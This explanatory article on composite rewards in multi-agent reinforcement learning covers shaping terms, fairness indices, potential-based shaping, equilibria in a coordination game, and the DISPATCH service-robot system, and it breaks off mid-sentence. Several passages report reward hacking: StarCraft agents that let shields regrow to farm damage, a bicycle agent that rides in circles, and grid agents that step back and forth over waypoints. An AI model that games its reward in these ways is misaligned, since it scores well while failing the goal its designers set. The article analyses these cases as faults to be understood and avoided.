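# Composite rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning and how their fairness, progress and safety terms distort or conflict

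## Rewards, agents and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the method to several programs in one environment, such as warehouse robots, drones that provide wireless coverage, or the units of an army in a strategy game.

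Designers of multi-agent systems often build the reward from several terms, such as a bonus for finishing, a penalty for collisions, and measures of progress and fairness. A composite reward adds or otherwise combines these terms into one number per time step. Training pushes this number up, but the intended goal (what the designer wants to happen, measured separately from the reward) may not improve with it and sometimes gets worse.

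### One agent

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and has to reach a parcel in cell 4. The robot is the agent. The state describes the current situation, which here is just the robot's cell. At each time step the robot takes an action (left, right or stay), the state changes accordingly, and the robot receives a reward of 10 if it reaches the parcel, which ends the episode, or 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. "Go right in every cell" is a policy, and so is "go right with probability 0.9, otherwise stay".

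Training tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the parcel arrives on the fourth step and has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that takes two extra steps gets 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. When outcomes depend on chance, researchers compare policies by their average return, usually written J.

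The action that earns the most immediate reward may not produce the highest return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a drone with a low battery hovering over a dense cluster of users. Staying earns more reward now, while leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

### Several agents

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes, a reward for each agent and a discount factor. All agents act at once, and their joint action determines what happens next. If a second robot enters the corridor, how good cell 3 is for the first robot depends on what the second does next. Each robot can treat the other as part of its surroundings, but those surroundings keep changing as the other learns.

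Agents also rarely see the whole state. A robot may know only its own position and what its sensors detect nearby, so remembering earlier observations helps. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) therefore defines an agent's local policy as a rule that maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. The joint policy is the set of all local policies.

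Rewards can be shared or individual. With a shared reward, the whole team receives one number, so every agent has the same objective, but it is hard to work out whose action earned the reward (the credit assignment problem). With individual rewards, the designer can train agents to maximise either the sum of all their rewards or only their own. In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), agents receive separate rewards but train to maximise the sum, so an agent should sometimes give up some of its own reward for the group. If each agent maximises only its own return, there may be no single best policy, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. A game can have several equilibria, and some may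 be worse for every agent than others.

Multi-agent methods differ in what information agents can use during training and afterwards. One controller could see everything and choose for everyone, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Bista's example, ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions at every step. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone. Most work takes a middle course that Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution. The learning algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. A central trainer can therefore easily compute a fairness term from the whole team's totals, while a deployed agent may have to behave fairly without knowing how the others are doing.

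### Why designers add terms

The simplest reward is given only at the end, if the team succeeds. Untrained agents act more or less at random, so they have to succeed by chance before they can learn anything from this reward. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (2025) makes this point about robot soccer, where a goal may require a particular chain of passes and runs. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions per step, which gives 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible ten-step sequences. Real tasks usually allow many winning sequences, so the odds are better than one in 95 trillion, but they can still be too low for random exploration to be practical.

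This problem is worse when no agent can succeed alone. In the rover task used in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), several rovers must observe the same point of interest together, and the team receives its reward only when the episode ends. A rover that finds the right place without enough other rovers there earns no reward for it.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies a grid world with this kind of dependence. Four agents must get past coloured laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour, which lets the others through, but dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Exits and gems each give a reward of +1, a death gives −1 and ends the episode, and crossing a laser gives nothing. The researchers trained five learning methods, including two built to discover useful subgoals,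 and none learned to complete the map. On a second map with two lasers, they added a team reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agents then learned a good policy much faster. When the researchers delayed that reward by one to four steps, the results got worse as the delay grew.

Giving agents more frequent rewards is not always enough. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small environment in which 3 of 101 possible transitions earned a reward and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. This made rewards slightly denser, yet random exploration found the exit less often. The important factor seems to be whether a reward arrives close to the step that made success possible.

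Adding reward terms often improves performance. *ERA* (2025) trained a vision-language model to carry out long household tasks in simulation. Rewarded only for success, the model completed 46% of them. Adding a reward for subgoals raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding one for good behaviour along the way raised it by 1, but adding both raised it to 60%. The benefit was much smaller on short manipulation tasks. Because terms interact, testing each one separately can give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the original reward arrived only once every agent had finished, and an extra term rewarded each agent for finishing its own part. Retraining without this term (an ablation) showed that it was crucial to learning the best policies.

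### Five kinds of term

Most of the terms that designers add fall into five kinds.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Typical form | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | Reaching states the agent has seldom seen | A bonus that shrinks with each visit | Guidance |
| Distance or progress term | Getting closer to a target | Minus the distance, or the distance gained since the last step | Guidance |
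| Fairness term | Even shares between agents or tasks | Minus a measure of inequality | Goal |
| Completion bonus | Finishing the task | A fixed amount at the end | Goal |
| Safety penalty | Collisions, near misses, broken limits | A deduction for each event | Goal |

An aggregation rule turns the terms into one number. The most familiar rule is a weighted sum, whose weights set how many collisions cancel out one finished task. Bista gives a reward of this type for drones that serve as flying base stations. It adds a term for service quality and subtracts terms for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. Too much weight on service may lead the drones to waste energy, and too much weight on energy may lead them to serve people badly. If the safety penalties are weak, the learned policy may break the constraints.

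The last column of the table separates goal terms from guidance terms. A goal term rewards something the designer wants for its own sake, such as finished tasks or fair treatment. A guidance term is meant only to speed up learning, and adding such terms to a reward is called reward shaping. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) write in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* that shaping should ideally improve learning "without altering the optimal policy", so the best behaviour should be the same with or without the guidance terms.

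Many guidance terms fail this test. Suppose the designer of the corridor tries to guide the robot by adding a bonus of 2 for every step that ends in cell 3, next to the parcel. Walking straight to the parcel now has a return of 8.91, while walking to cell 3 and staying there forever has a return of 0.9² × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 16.2. The best policy is therefore to stand beside the parcel and never touch it, and any bonus above 1 has the same effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses like this can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. Giving the bonus only once would fix the problem in the corridor, but in other tasks even a one-time bonus can make a detour worthwhile. Exploration bonuses are not guaranteed to pass the test either, as Molinghen and Lenaerts point out. Potential-based shaping, in which the added reward is the discounted change in a score given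 to each state, does have that guarantee.

A goal term, unlike a progress term, should change which policy is best. Suppose two robots share a warehouse, and the fastest plan has one of them do nearly all the carrying. A designer who wants even wear adds a fairness term so that the fastest plan is no longer the best one. A method that cancels the effect of added terms on the best policy is therefore right for a progress term but would make a fairness term useless.

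Whether a reward term is guidance or a goal term depends on the designer's purpose, so the same formula can be either. A reward for reaching new ground is guidance for a robot that has to find one object, but it is a goal term for a team that has to map a building. A collision penalty is normally a goal term, but it can be guidance if a crash already ends the episode and forfeits the completion bonus, and the designer adds the penalty only so that agents learn to avoid crashes sooner.

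### Measuring fairness

A fairness term needs a number for how unequal a set of shares is. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The other common choice is Jain's index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems. For n parties with shares x₁ to xₙ it is

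$$J_{\text{Jain}} = \frac{\left(\sum x_i\right)^2}{n \sum x_i^2}$$

Take three robots that have made 1, 3 and 5 deliveries. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the CV is 0.54. Jain's index is 9² / (3 × 35) = 0.77. The two measures carry the same information, because the index equals 1 / (1 + CV²). (This holds when the standard deviation divides by n. Dividing by n − 1 instead gives a CV of 0.67 for the same robots, which is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.)

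The coefficient of variation (CV) and Jain's index use different scales. The CV is 0 when all shares are equal, and its upper limit rises with the number of parties. Jain's index runs from 1/n, when one of n parties has everything, to 1, when all shares are equal. Jain's index is also easier to interpret. If 10 people out of 100 split the money equally and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who get any money, while the CV is 3.

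Neither measure reflects the total number of deliveries. Three robots with one delivery each score a perfect 1, although they have done a third of the work of the robots above. If the busiest robot makes one more delivery, so that the totals are 1, 3 and 6, the index falls from 0.77 to 0.72, even though no robot has lost anything and a customer has received a parcel. Jain, Chiu and Hawe prove that this holds generally and regard it as desirable, since giving more to an already favoured user makes the allocation less equal. Inside a reward, though, a useful action can lower the fairness term, and whether the robot still has a reason to take it depends on the weights.

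### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring higher on the reward while doing worse on the intended goal. The corridor robot that stands next to its parcel is a toy example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes a real case involving a team of agents in a set of StarCraft II battles. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy health and shields, as a step towards winning. Some enemy units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to leave those units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again.

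Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take two reward functions, one standing for the reward used in training and one for the intended goal, and write J₁ and J₂ for the average return of a policy under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

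In words, moving from π to π′ raises the training reward and lowers the goal. Ties do not count.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the training reward counts only the attic, it forms a hackable pair with the owner's reward, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. If the training reward leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to the owner's reward. An incomplete reward can thus be harmless, at least when the choice is among a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every useful pair is hackable once every randomised policy is allowed.

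Under this definition, a pair can be hackable even if training never finds the bad policy, so calling a reward hackable is a weaker claim than saying that a particular team of agents hacked it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to the second claim. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the training reward and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the training reward earns less true reward than the base policy. For a composite reward, the same agents trained without the extra term would make a natural base policy. Comparing them with the agents trained with the term requires measuring the goal independently of the reward.

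## Which added rewards change the outcome of a two-agent coordination game

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

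The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the line gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until it has earned more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for each step back, a step back gives −4, and going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

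Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this repair a general form. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The designer can choose any potentials, including bad ones, and the best policy stays the same.

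### Why the added rewards cancel out

Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps it is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the episode goes on forever and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to nothing (provided the potentials have a limit), and the shaped return is

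$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

A plain distance penalty does not have this property. In the corridor from the previous section, a robot starts in cell 0, a parcel worth 10 lies in cell 4, and γ is 0.9. This version adds a door beside cell 0, and leaving through it ends the episode with no reward. One designer deducts 2 after each step for every cell of distance left to the parcel, but deducts nothing for leaving. Another uses the same distances to define a potential Φ, which is −8 in cell 0, −6 in cell 1 and so on up to 0 at the parcel, and is also 0 outside the door.

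| Policy | Original return | With the distance penalty | With the distance potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the parcel | 7.29 | −3.93 | 15.29 |
| Leave by the door | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Stay in cell 0 forever | 0 | −80 | 8 |

The penalty subtracts 6, 4 and 2 on the first three steps of the walk, which outweighs the reward for the parcel, so the best policy is to leave. The potential adds exactly 8 to every policy's return, so walking to the parcel is still better than the alternatives by 7.29. The potential can still guide learning because a robot that walks receives the 8 in four large instalments, while a robot that stays receives it in endless small ones.

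The ideal potential for a state is the highest return the agent can get from there, because the agent then only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would not need the agent to learn, so in practice designers estimate them. Klassen describes an example from the experiments of Ng and colleagues, in which an agent crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and each move works as intended 80% of the time. They estimated the remaining penalty by dividing the number of cells to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

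*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot. It found that the potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to how heavily the designer weighted them. The lower sensitivity fits the theory, since doubling a potential cannot change which policy is best.

### A game with a safe option

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee from a single agent's best policy to the Nash equilibria of a game in which several agents learn at once. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, in which shaping changes the return of each of its policies by the same −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore doesn't affect whether that agent can gain by changing its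 policy. This is true of every agent, so the game has the same equilibria with and without shaping.

Two agents then trained on a small six-state game based on an earlier one by Boutilier. At each step, each agent chooses action a or b.

- In state 1, where every episode starts, only agent 1's choice counts. Action a leads to state 2 and action b to state 3.
- In state 2, the agents go to state 4 and receive +10 if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, they go to state 5 and receive −10.
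- In state 3, every choice leads to state 6 and +9.

Agent 1 decides whether the pair takes a safe reward of 9 or tries for 10 at the risk of losing 10. Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria: both agents choose a in state 2, both choose b there, or agent 1 takes the safe route. Choosing different actions in state 2 is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better by going to state 3.

The safe route is an equilibrium even though 10 is available, because agent 1 cannot change agent 2's policy. If agent 2 would choose a in state 2 with a probability between 5% and 95%, agent 1's expected reward from going there is at most 9, so it gains nothing by leaving the safe route. Agent 2 gains nothing by changing its policy either, since its choices make no difference once agent 1 has gone to state 3.

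The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state (Q-values) and corrects an entry after every step. The discount factor was 1. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version for 100,000 episodes and repeated it 100 times, with four versions of the reward:

- no added reward;
- a good potential of 5 in state 1, 10 in state 2 and 15 in state 4, where the agents have matched;
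- a bad potential of 5 in state 1, 10 in state 2 and 15 in state 5, where they have failed to match;
- plain bonuses, not based on potentials, of 5, 10 and 30 for entering states 1, 2 and 5.

The table gives the total reward for each outcome. For the two potentials, the total includes the final step out of state 4, 5 or 6, which subtracts that state's potential.

| Added reward | Same action | Different actions | Safe route | What the agents learned |
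|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −10 | 9 | Best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Good potential | 5 | −15 | 4 | Best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Bad potential | 5 | −15 | 4 | Safe route; best equilibrium 0% of the time |
| Plain bonuses | 25 | 35 | 14 | Different actions |

The plain bonuses changed the game's equilibria. Agents that choose different actions collect 5 + 10 + 30 and lose 10, for a total of 35. Agents that match collect 5 + 10 plus the real reward of 10, for a total of 25. An agent that matches its partner can now gain 10 by switching, so the two matching outcomes are no longer equilibria. The safe route is no longer an equilibrium either, because agent 1 can expect at least 30 in state 2 by choosing the better action against whatever agent 2 does there.

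The plain bonus for state 5 was twice as large as the bad potential, so the test did not compare the two kinds of shaping on equal terms. With a plain bonus of 15, choosing different actions would have been worth 20 in total, still less than the 25 for matching. This bonus would also have removed the safe equilibrium, because the bonus of 10 for entering state 2 makes the risky route better than the safe one whatever agent 2 does. A bonus that changes the equilibria can therefore help by luck, but the designer has to calculate the payoffs of the particular game to know whether it does.

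### Why preserved equilibria were not enough

The good and bad potentials have identical rows of totals, yet one always led to the best equilibrium and the other never did. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how this can happen. It compares an agent that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. Given the same experiences, the two agents make the same updates to their Q-values and choose actions with the same probabilities. A potential therefore works like an initial estimate of each state's value.

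When one agent learns alone in a fixed environment, Q-learning eventually corrects a wrong belief, as long as the agent keeps trying every action. A bad potential only slows it down, although Wiewiora warns that starting values that are too low can make the search for a goal extremely slow. With two learners, each agent's early choices also determine what the other experiences. The bad potential probably led the agents to choose different actions in state 2, and the resulting losses taught agent 1 to take the safe route. After that they rarely visited state 2, so they had little chance to learn to match their actions. Devlin and Kudenko describe the same kind of problem, in which shaping steers agents away from the better equilibrium before they have experienced it often enough.

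Agents trained with the bad potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. A designer who measured only how quickly the agents reached a stable policy would have judged the bad potential a success. The good potential was faster still by a more useful measure, the likelihood of choosing the best equilibrium. After 2,000 episodes, its agents were already more likely to choose that equilibrium than unshaped agents ever became.

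Preserving the equilibria therefore prevents new stable outcomes but does not determine which of the existing ones the agents will reach. That may be enough if all the equilibria are acceptable, but if some are much worse than others, the designer has to check what the agents learned. Shaping without potentials can also create new, bad equilibria. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that arbitrary reward terms for individual agents may encourage free-riding or stabilise undesirable conventions.

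### When the guarantee holds

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the equilibrium result by a different method and allowed each agent to have its own potential. They also proved, as a converse, that if an added term is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibrium.

The counterexample has three states. Agent 1 can go from the first state to the last directly or through the middle one, and the other agents' actions have no effect. Suppose the direct route has a real reward of 2, and the added term gives a total of 4 more on the longer route. Agent 1 then does better by 2 on the direct route without the added term, and by 2 on the longer route with it. A potential-based term cannot cause this reversal because it adds the same total on both routes.

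*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential-based shaping as the only added reward that preserves the best policies whatever the rules for how states change, and extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about those rules. A bonus that isn't potential-based may still be harmless in a particular environment. The corridor robot, for example, still fetches its parcel if the bonus for being in cell 3 is below 1. But that limit depends on the length of the corridor, the value of the parcel and the discount factor, so a designer who changes any of them has to recalculate it.

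The guarantee also depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. One is that the γ in the shaping formula must equal the learner's discount factor. Suppose the designer gives cell 3 a potential of 20 and all other cells 0, but adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the γ. Entering cell 3 then adds 20 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 20. The robot that walks to the parcel has a return of 8.91, while the robot that stays in cell 3 forever has a return of 16.2 because the 20 is never subtracted. These returns match those for the bonus of 2 per step in the previous section, because leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step, which is 0.1 × 20 = 2 in cell 3. With the γ restored, the returns are 7.29 and 0, the same as without shaping.

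The end of an episode can cause a similar problem. Devlin and Kudenko's proof uses infinite sequences of steps, but most training runs stop at a final state or a time limit, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum of rewards. This term can change the best policy because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. When γ is above about 0.1, an agent one step away from both gets a higher total, including the shaping reward, by entering the state with no reward.

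Grześ showed that the same mistake can create a new equilibrium in the coordination game. Suppose episodes stop as soon as the agents reach state 4, 5 or 6, and only state 5 has a potential. Without discounting, choosing different actions becomes an equilibrium once that potential exceeds 20, because it then outweighs the difference between the rewards of −10 and +10. The 15 in Devlin and Kudenko's bad potential is below 20, so their result does not depend on how they treated the final step.

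The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero does not work because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum.

The potential must also depend on the state and not on what the other agents do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If each agent receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. With payoffs of 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects, the sums are 6, 2 and 5, so an agent always gains by cooperating. This changes the game, which is what a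 designer wants when adding a goal term for cooperation or fairness.

### Several objectives at once

A composite reward often combines objectives that a designer could instead keep as separate returns. One policy then beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy beats form the Pareto front. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion et al., 2017) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, for one agent or several.

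The cancelling sum makes it plausible that adding a potential leaves the Pareto front unchanged. Suppose three policies score (5, 3), (4, 4) and (3, 3) on speed and fairness. The first two form the front, and the third is worse than either. A potential that adds 2 to every policy's fairness return changes the scores to (5, 5), (4, 6) and (3, 5), and the same two policies still form the front.

The choice between those two policies depends on the aggregation rule. With a weighted sum, the choice is the same before and after shaping, because every policy gains the same amount. If policies are ranked by their worst score, (4, 4) beats (5, 3) before shaping. Shaping changes these scores to (4, 6) and (5, 5), so the second policy now ranks higher, although it is the faster and less fair of the two. A designer who uses such a rule, or a fairness index calculated from returns, should apply it to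 the returns before shaping.

### Shaping that agents learn for themselves

*MARS-RA* (2026), a method for teams of embodied agents, computes the potential from estimates of how much each agent contributes, so designers don't have to write it by hand. These estimates change during training, so the potential depends on time as well as on the state. The added rewards still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when an agent leaves a state equals the potential added when it entered. *MARS-RA* also sets the potential to zero at final states. Exploration bonuses can also be based on a potential, as the section on drone teams explains.

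*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead replaces the original reward with a learned one. The system alternates between two phases. In the first, agents train on the learned reward while the system stores short stretches of their behaviour. In the second, the system takes pairs of these stretches and adjusts the learned reward so that it ranks each pair in the same order as the original reward does. Agents receive the learned reward at every step, even if the original reward is rare.

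Abboud and Gal proved that a learned reward keeps the equilibria if it ranks every possible course of events correctly for each agent and nothing happens by chance. Both conditions are demanding. In the coordination game, a learned reward of −10, −9 and 10 for outcomes worth −10, 9 and 10 ranks them correctly. But if agent 2 chooses at random in state 2, going there is worth 0 on average to agent 1 under either reward. The safe route is better than that under the original reward, where it is worth 9, but worse under the learned reward, where it is worth −9. Agents that are still learning usually choose with some randomness, so the theorem motivates the design of ARMS but doesn't guarantee its results.

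In the experiments, agents had to reach one target after another on a 20 × 20 grid without blocking each other. A path planner gave each agent a route, and the agent earned 0.01 whenever it stepped onto a waypoint. To make the reward sparse, the environment delivered the accumulated amount only every 20 steps. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS to training without shaping and to shaping with a potential based on grid distance. They trained the agents with the standard methods IPPO, in which each agent estimates returns from its own observations, and MAPPO, which uses a central estimator during training.

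Sixteen agents trained by IPPO accumulated 2,156 of the original reward with ARMS, compared with 1,307 with the distance potential and 1,213 without shaping. But the 16 ARMS agents trained with the same low exploration setting together reached an average of only 0.002 targets per time step, or about one target every two 256-step episodes. Many had learned to move back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward on every other step.

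This is much the same fault as in the bicycle experiment. The environment rewarded stepping onto a waypoint and deducted nothing for stepping off it. If the original reward favours moving back and forth, a learned reward that ranks behaviour in the same order will too, and adding a potential-based term would not remove the fault. Both methods preserve what the designer's original reward favours, whether or not that reward matches the intended goal.

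Abboud and Gal attribute the problem to a feedback loop in which agents that block each other produce a narrow range of behaviour, the learned reward adapts to that range, and the agents then learn from that reward. Raising the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35, which encourages more varied actions, increased the rate for the 16 agents from 0.002 to 0.031, or about eight targets per episode, though results varied widely between runs. The rate for 32 agents rose from 0.010 to 0.118. For 8 agents trained with MAPPO, it rose only from 0.003 to 0.005.

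With the higher setting, ARMS agents also collided less on 50 new maps. Teams of 16 trained by IPPO averaged 1.96 collisions per time step with ARMS, 2.96 with the distance potential and 2.88 without shaping. But Abboud and Gal report the number of targets reached only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether ARMS teams completed more of the task than the others.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each agent its own reward network, which took only that agent's local observations and actions as input. Each network's output was added directly to the reward, without the potential-based form that would make these additions cancel out. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The environment's reward penalized collisions and distance from the landmarks. Under all methods, the agents also received a hand-written bonus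 of 0.5 per covered landmark and a bonus for getting close. Akella trained each method for 5,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, with three random seeds.

| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward for each agent | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The small difference in performance between the learned rewards and IPPO was not statistically significant. Akella concludes that agents need central coordination during training. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it covers one task, one reward network design and three seeds. MAPPO also used a higher learning rate and more passes over its data than the other methods.

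MAPPO's lead is hard to interpret because it earned by far the most reward while covering the fewest landmarks. The environment's own reward consists only of deductions, so MAPPO's average of 1.92 must include some of the added bonuses. Its agents could have earned the bonus for getting close by hovering near landmarks without covering them. Akella suggests that they learned complementary positions that reduce the total distance. Separate figures for distances and collisions would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Akella does not report them.

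## Service robots trained on five reward terms

DISPATCH, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2025, trains teams of up to ten robots on five reward terms at once, compared with two agents and one added reward in the coordination game. The robots have to find tasks in a walled area, travel to them and work on them until they are finished.

Each simulated episode places equal numbers of robots and tasks at random on a square map, along with obstacles and walls. Every task has a workload and a weight representing its urgency. The robots differ in how efficiently they work on each task, and a robot with an efficiency of 0.5 takes twice as long as one with 1. A robot senses only its surroundings and exchanges messages with nearby robots, which can relay them further. Liu and colleagues built the simulation on Fair-MARL, the subject of the next section, and call their training method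 EG-MARL.

### The assignment that acts as teacher

At the start of each training episode, a central program uses information about the whole map to decide which robot should serve which task. The program solves a problem named after Eisenberg and Gale, which gives EG-MARL its first two letters:

$$\max_x \sum_j w_j \log\Big(\sum_i u_{ji}\, x_{ji}\Big), \qquad u_{ji} = 0.97^{\,d_{ij}} \times \text{efficiency}_{ji}$$

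Here w_j is the weight of task j, x_ji is the share of robot i assigned to task j, and u_ji is the utility task j gets from robot i, which falls slightly with the distance d_ij between them. The logarithm makes the assignment fairer by favouring tasks that would otherwise get poor service. Raising one task's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the objective as raising another's from 0.5 to 1.

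Take two tasks of equal weight and two robots with these invented utilities:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Task 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Maximising total utility assigns A to task 1 and B to task 2, for a total of 1.2. The opposite pairing gives task 1 a utility of 0.6 and task 2 a utility of 0.5, for a total of only 1.1. It still scores higher under the Eisenberg–Gale objective, because the logarithms of its utilities add up to −1.20 instead of −1.61. If task 1 had a weight of 3, the first pairing would score higher, with −1.61 against −2.23.

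The formula comes from economics, where it describes a market in which buyers with fixed budgets divide up a stock of goods. In DISPATCH the tasks are the buyers, their weights are the budgets and the robots are the goods. Hosseini and Vazirani (2021), in *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets*, explain that when every buyer has the same budget, the formula gives both the market equilibrium and the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the buyers' utilities. The two solutions differ once each buyer must receive exactly one unit of goods, as a task does when it gets one robot. The bargaining solution is still efficient, in that no buyer can gain without another losing, but a buyer may now prefer what another received, as task 1 in the example would prefer robot A.

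A weaker guarantee still holds if goods can be split. Hosseini and Vazirani prove that, with n buyers and linear utilities, each buyer gets at least 1/(2n) of the utility it would get from owning everything, which is 1/14 for seven tasks of equal weight. In the example, the best split would have robot A spend about 8% of its time on task 1 and the rest on task 2. But EG-MARL sends each robot only to the task that has the largest share of its time, so the guarantee may not hold for the assignment that the robots learn from.

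Distance has little influence on the teacher's choice. The largest map in the experiments is 2.9 units wide, so a straight line across it is at most 4.1 units long. A robot's utility is multiplied by 0.97 for each unit of distance, so crossing the whole map reduces it by only 12%, while an efficiency of 0.5 instead of 1 halves it. The teacher mostly matches skills and weights, whereas the reward penalises distance heavily.

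### What each term pays for

The table gives the reward for robot i at time step t, where d_i is its distance to its assigned task and ΔW is the work it does in that step. Liu and colleagues write the decay rate β as γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor.

| Term | Reward | When the robot receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $\eta_0 e^{-\beta t}$ | On finding a new task |
| Fair assignment | $-d_i$, plus $R_{\text{arr}}$ on arrival | Every step; the arrival bonus once |
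| Progress | $\kappa\,\Delta W$ | Every step of work on the assigned task |
| Completion | $R_{\text{comp}}$ | On finishing a task |
| Collision | A deduction | On hitting a robot, obstacle or wall |

The team's reward is the sum over all robots:

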